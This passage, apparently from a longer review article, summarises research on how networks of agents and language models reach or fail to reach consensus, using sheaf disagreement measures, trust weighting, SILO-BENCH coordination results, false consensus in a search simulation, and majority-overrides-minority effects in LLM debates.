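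If $D$ is zero, every linked pair agrees, so the beliefs are consistent across the network. Chergui and colleagues call it *hidden disagreement* when each link can be reconciled on its own but no set of beliefs satisfies all the links together, as in the ring. If each agent holds one number and expresses it in the same way to every neighbour, hidden disagreement can arise in as many independent ways as the network has independent loops.

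A total of zero is still weak evidence that agents share a view. In *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, Hansen and Ghrist (2020) developed the method for opinions in social networks. They stress that two people can express the same opinion while privately holding different ones. In one version of their model, agents remove disagreement by changing what they say instead of what they think. Agents with no shared vocabulary also get a total of zero, because they have nothing to compare.

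With more than two agents, the evaluator has to choose what each pair should compare. In *Communication-as-Control*, a position paper on drone teams, Imani and Lan argue that large teams need to agree only on the intentions, commitments and hazards that affect decisions they make together.

### Does it matter who talks to whom?

Chergui and colleagues calculated how long agents in differently connected networks would take to reach consistent beliefs, given a deadline of 100 milliseconds. A tree, which has no loops, took 149 milliseconds and missed the deadline. A ring took 70, and a network linking every pair of agents took 3. More links made agreement faster but also created more loops. They recommend that at least one agent in each loop of a dense network check its beliefs against direct measurements.

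These timings came from a statistical stand-in for the language models, and the underlying theory assumes that each exchange brings the agents' expressed beliefs closer together. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested a similar assumption on eight small language models. In each of 73,080 exchanges, a model gave its probability for a claim, saw another agent's opinion, and gave a new probability. Models sometimes moved away from the other agent's opinion, or to a more extreme position than either had held, which can't happen if a model averages the two opinions.

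Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in what the agents ended up believing. The wording of the messages and each model's tendency to drift mattered much more. Populations based on four of the eight models became confident of false claims. A small drift is enough to cause this, because an average belief that starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point each round reaches 100% after 70 rounds.

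The two studies measure different things, since a network can affect how fast agents agree without changing what they agree on. But Dhayalkar's results are a good reason not to rely on the network's structure alone to prevent a shared mistake.

### Four wrong agents and one right one

In the emergency that Chergui and colleagues simulated, four of the five agents mistook a signalling storm, a flood of reconnecting devices, for an idle network. One of the four was the Traffic Balancer, which had to decide what to do. Only the Mobility Manager was right. Switching off capacity because the network seemed idle could have turned the congestion into an outage.

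Ranking peers by disagreement put the Mobility Manager last, while dividing each peer's stated confidence by its departure from the report its data justified put it first. The Balancer converted this ratio into a trust weight between 0 and 1. The averages over 80 rounds were:

| Peer | Its reading | Stated confidence | Departure from expected report | Trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Manager | Storm | 40.0 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
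| Energy Saver | Idle | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| Slice Guardian | Idle | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Anomaly Detector | Idle | 2.9 | 12.0 | 0.04 |

The Balancer also gave its own mistaken belief a low weight, 0.17. This let it recover the correct action, but only when it modelled its peers to the right depth:

| Depth | What the Balancer takes into account | Share of decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only its own belief | 0 |
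| 1 | What its peers believe | 0.05 |
| 2 | Also what each peer should have believed, given its data | 1.00 |
| 3 | Also what each peer believes about the Balancer's beliefs | 0.083 |

Chergui and colleagues explain the collapse at depth 3 by pointing out that no network measurement can check a guess about what a peer thinks the Balancer believes. They conclude that agents should always stop at depth 2, but one constructed event in a single cell of a network, tested with five models of a billion parameters each, is weak evidence for such a general rule.

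The trust weights also depended heavily on stated confidence. The Mobility Manager's report departed further from expectations than the reports of two mistaken peers, but it received the highest weight because it was over ten times as confident. If the Energy Saver had been equally confident and its departure had stayed the same, its ratio of confidence to departure would have been 40/2.6, or about 15, compared with 6 for the Mobility Manager. Chergui and colleagues expect the departure to rise when an agent is confidently wrong, but the scenario didn't test this because its mistaken agents were unsure of themselves.

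Following the most confident agent would probably have worked just as well. A better test would include cases where the majority is right and a confident dissenter is wrong.

### Exchanging information and combining it

Even without a misleading majority, a group may share all the information it needs and still get the answer wrong. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 copies of a language model. The agents could exchange messages or files for up to 100 rounds before submitting their answers. The easiest tasks involved combining one result from each agent, for example to find the largest number. Others required exchanges between neighbours, as in a running total, and the hardest involved reorganising all the data, as in sorting.

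The success rate is the share of agents that submit the correct answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, it fell steeply as teams grew:

| Task | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine results | 85.0% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Exchange with neighbours | 61.7% | 55.3% | 28.3% | 29.5% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Reorganise everything | 36.2% | 17.2% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |

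To find out where teams went wrong, Liu and colleagues also gave partial credit for nearly right answers. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek averaged 88% for partial correctness and 62% for success. The researchers interpret the gap as a failure to combine information that the agents had already exchanged. This is plausible, but an agent might also earn partial credit from its own data alone.

The message logs are better evidence. Of about 300 runs that Liu and colleagues classified, 153 succeeded. In 86 runs, agents had all the data they needed but calculated the wrong answer, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others, and in 90 runs, they submitted conflicting answers. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

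In one run, 86 of 100 agents gave the same answer and the remaining 14 gave 11 other answers among them. About 74% of pairs of agents matched, even though the group did not reach consensus. In other runs, a single outlier prevented complete success.

Coordination explains only part of the decline, because larger teams also had more data to process. When Liu and colleagues gave all the data to one copy of GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate on the easiest tasks fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with 100 agents' worth. Teams did worse than the single agent at every size, but exactly how much coordination lowered their success rate is uncertain, because the paper reports two different averages for two-agent teams using this model: 62% across the three types of task in this comparison, and 34% in its overall results.

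Each team consisted of copies of one model, and Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Searching together in the wrong place

Frequent messages can lead a group to a false consensus. *The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulation in which four agents search a grid of 2,500 squares for a hidden target. The agents are simple programs, not language models. Each sees only nearby squares, keeps a probability for every square on the grid, and moves toward the square with the highest probability.

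Farr and colleagues count a false consensus when the agents' beliefs are nearly the same but the search fails. They measure the difference between beliefs on a scale from 0 to 0.69, and the cut-off is 0.2. With 200 steps to get three agents to the target, and no lost or delayed messages, the results were:

| What the agents send | Success | False consensus | Other failures | Average difference in beliefs |
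|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 0% | 86.6% | 0.409 |
| Their best guess, at every step | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Their five likeliest squares, at every step | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 0.005 |
| The same, but only after a marked change in certainty | 70.5% | 2.4% | 27.1% | 0.043 |

A score based on agreement between beliefs would rank the agents that sent their best guess highest, although they succeeded only half as often as the agents that sent messages only when their certainty changed. When agents sent messages at every step and failed, they always agreed with each other.

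Farr and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. One agent becomes confident of the wrong square and tells the others, which become more confident and repeat the claim back to it. The agents treat each repetition as new evidence, even though none of them has observed anything new. Having agents send messages only when their certainty changes markedly breaks the loop, and it cut the number of messages from about 1,600 per search to 23.

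The definition of false consensus also covers agents that all have no idea where the target is, because their beliefs are similar too. An evaluator should check how confident the agents are as well as how similar their beliefs are.

### When the majority is wrong

Language models can also persuade each other to abandon a right answer. In a separate 2026 paper, also called *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this by having ten copies of a small model debate difficult questions for three rounds. Agreement rose to as much as 90.1%. In the worst case, the share of questions for which at least one agent had the right answer was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the group got right by voting. Agents that reviewed their own answers instead of debating did at least as well and used less than half as much text.

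Larger groups may make it harder for a correct minority to prevail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports how often a minority that started with the right answer changed the outcome, and how often a wrong majority overrode it:

| Agents | Minority prevailed (share of all debates) | Majority overrode it (share of all debates) | Minority's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
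| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

The larger groups also included additional models, so size may not be the only reason for the decline. Confidence was a poor guide to which groups were right, rising by 10.5 points during debates that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 points during those that ended in a right one.

How easily an agent gives in to its peers depends on its size. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave models seven peers and varied how many of them opposed the group's wrong answer. Models with up to 4 billion parameters followed the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when no peer opposed it, 25.2% when two did, and 3.5% when four did. The rate fell sharply only once the peers opposing the wrong answer outnumbered those supporting it. Models with at least 27 billion parameters followed it only 7.1% of the time when no peer opposed it, and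 less often with each additional peer that did.

A group can reach the right answer more often by checking the evidence instead of counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests a system that examines the points where the agents' reasoning diverges. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the system chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a language model acting as judge and, by definition, 0% for a majority vote. When the majority was right, the system chose the right answer 97% of the time.
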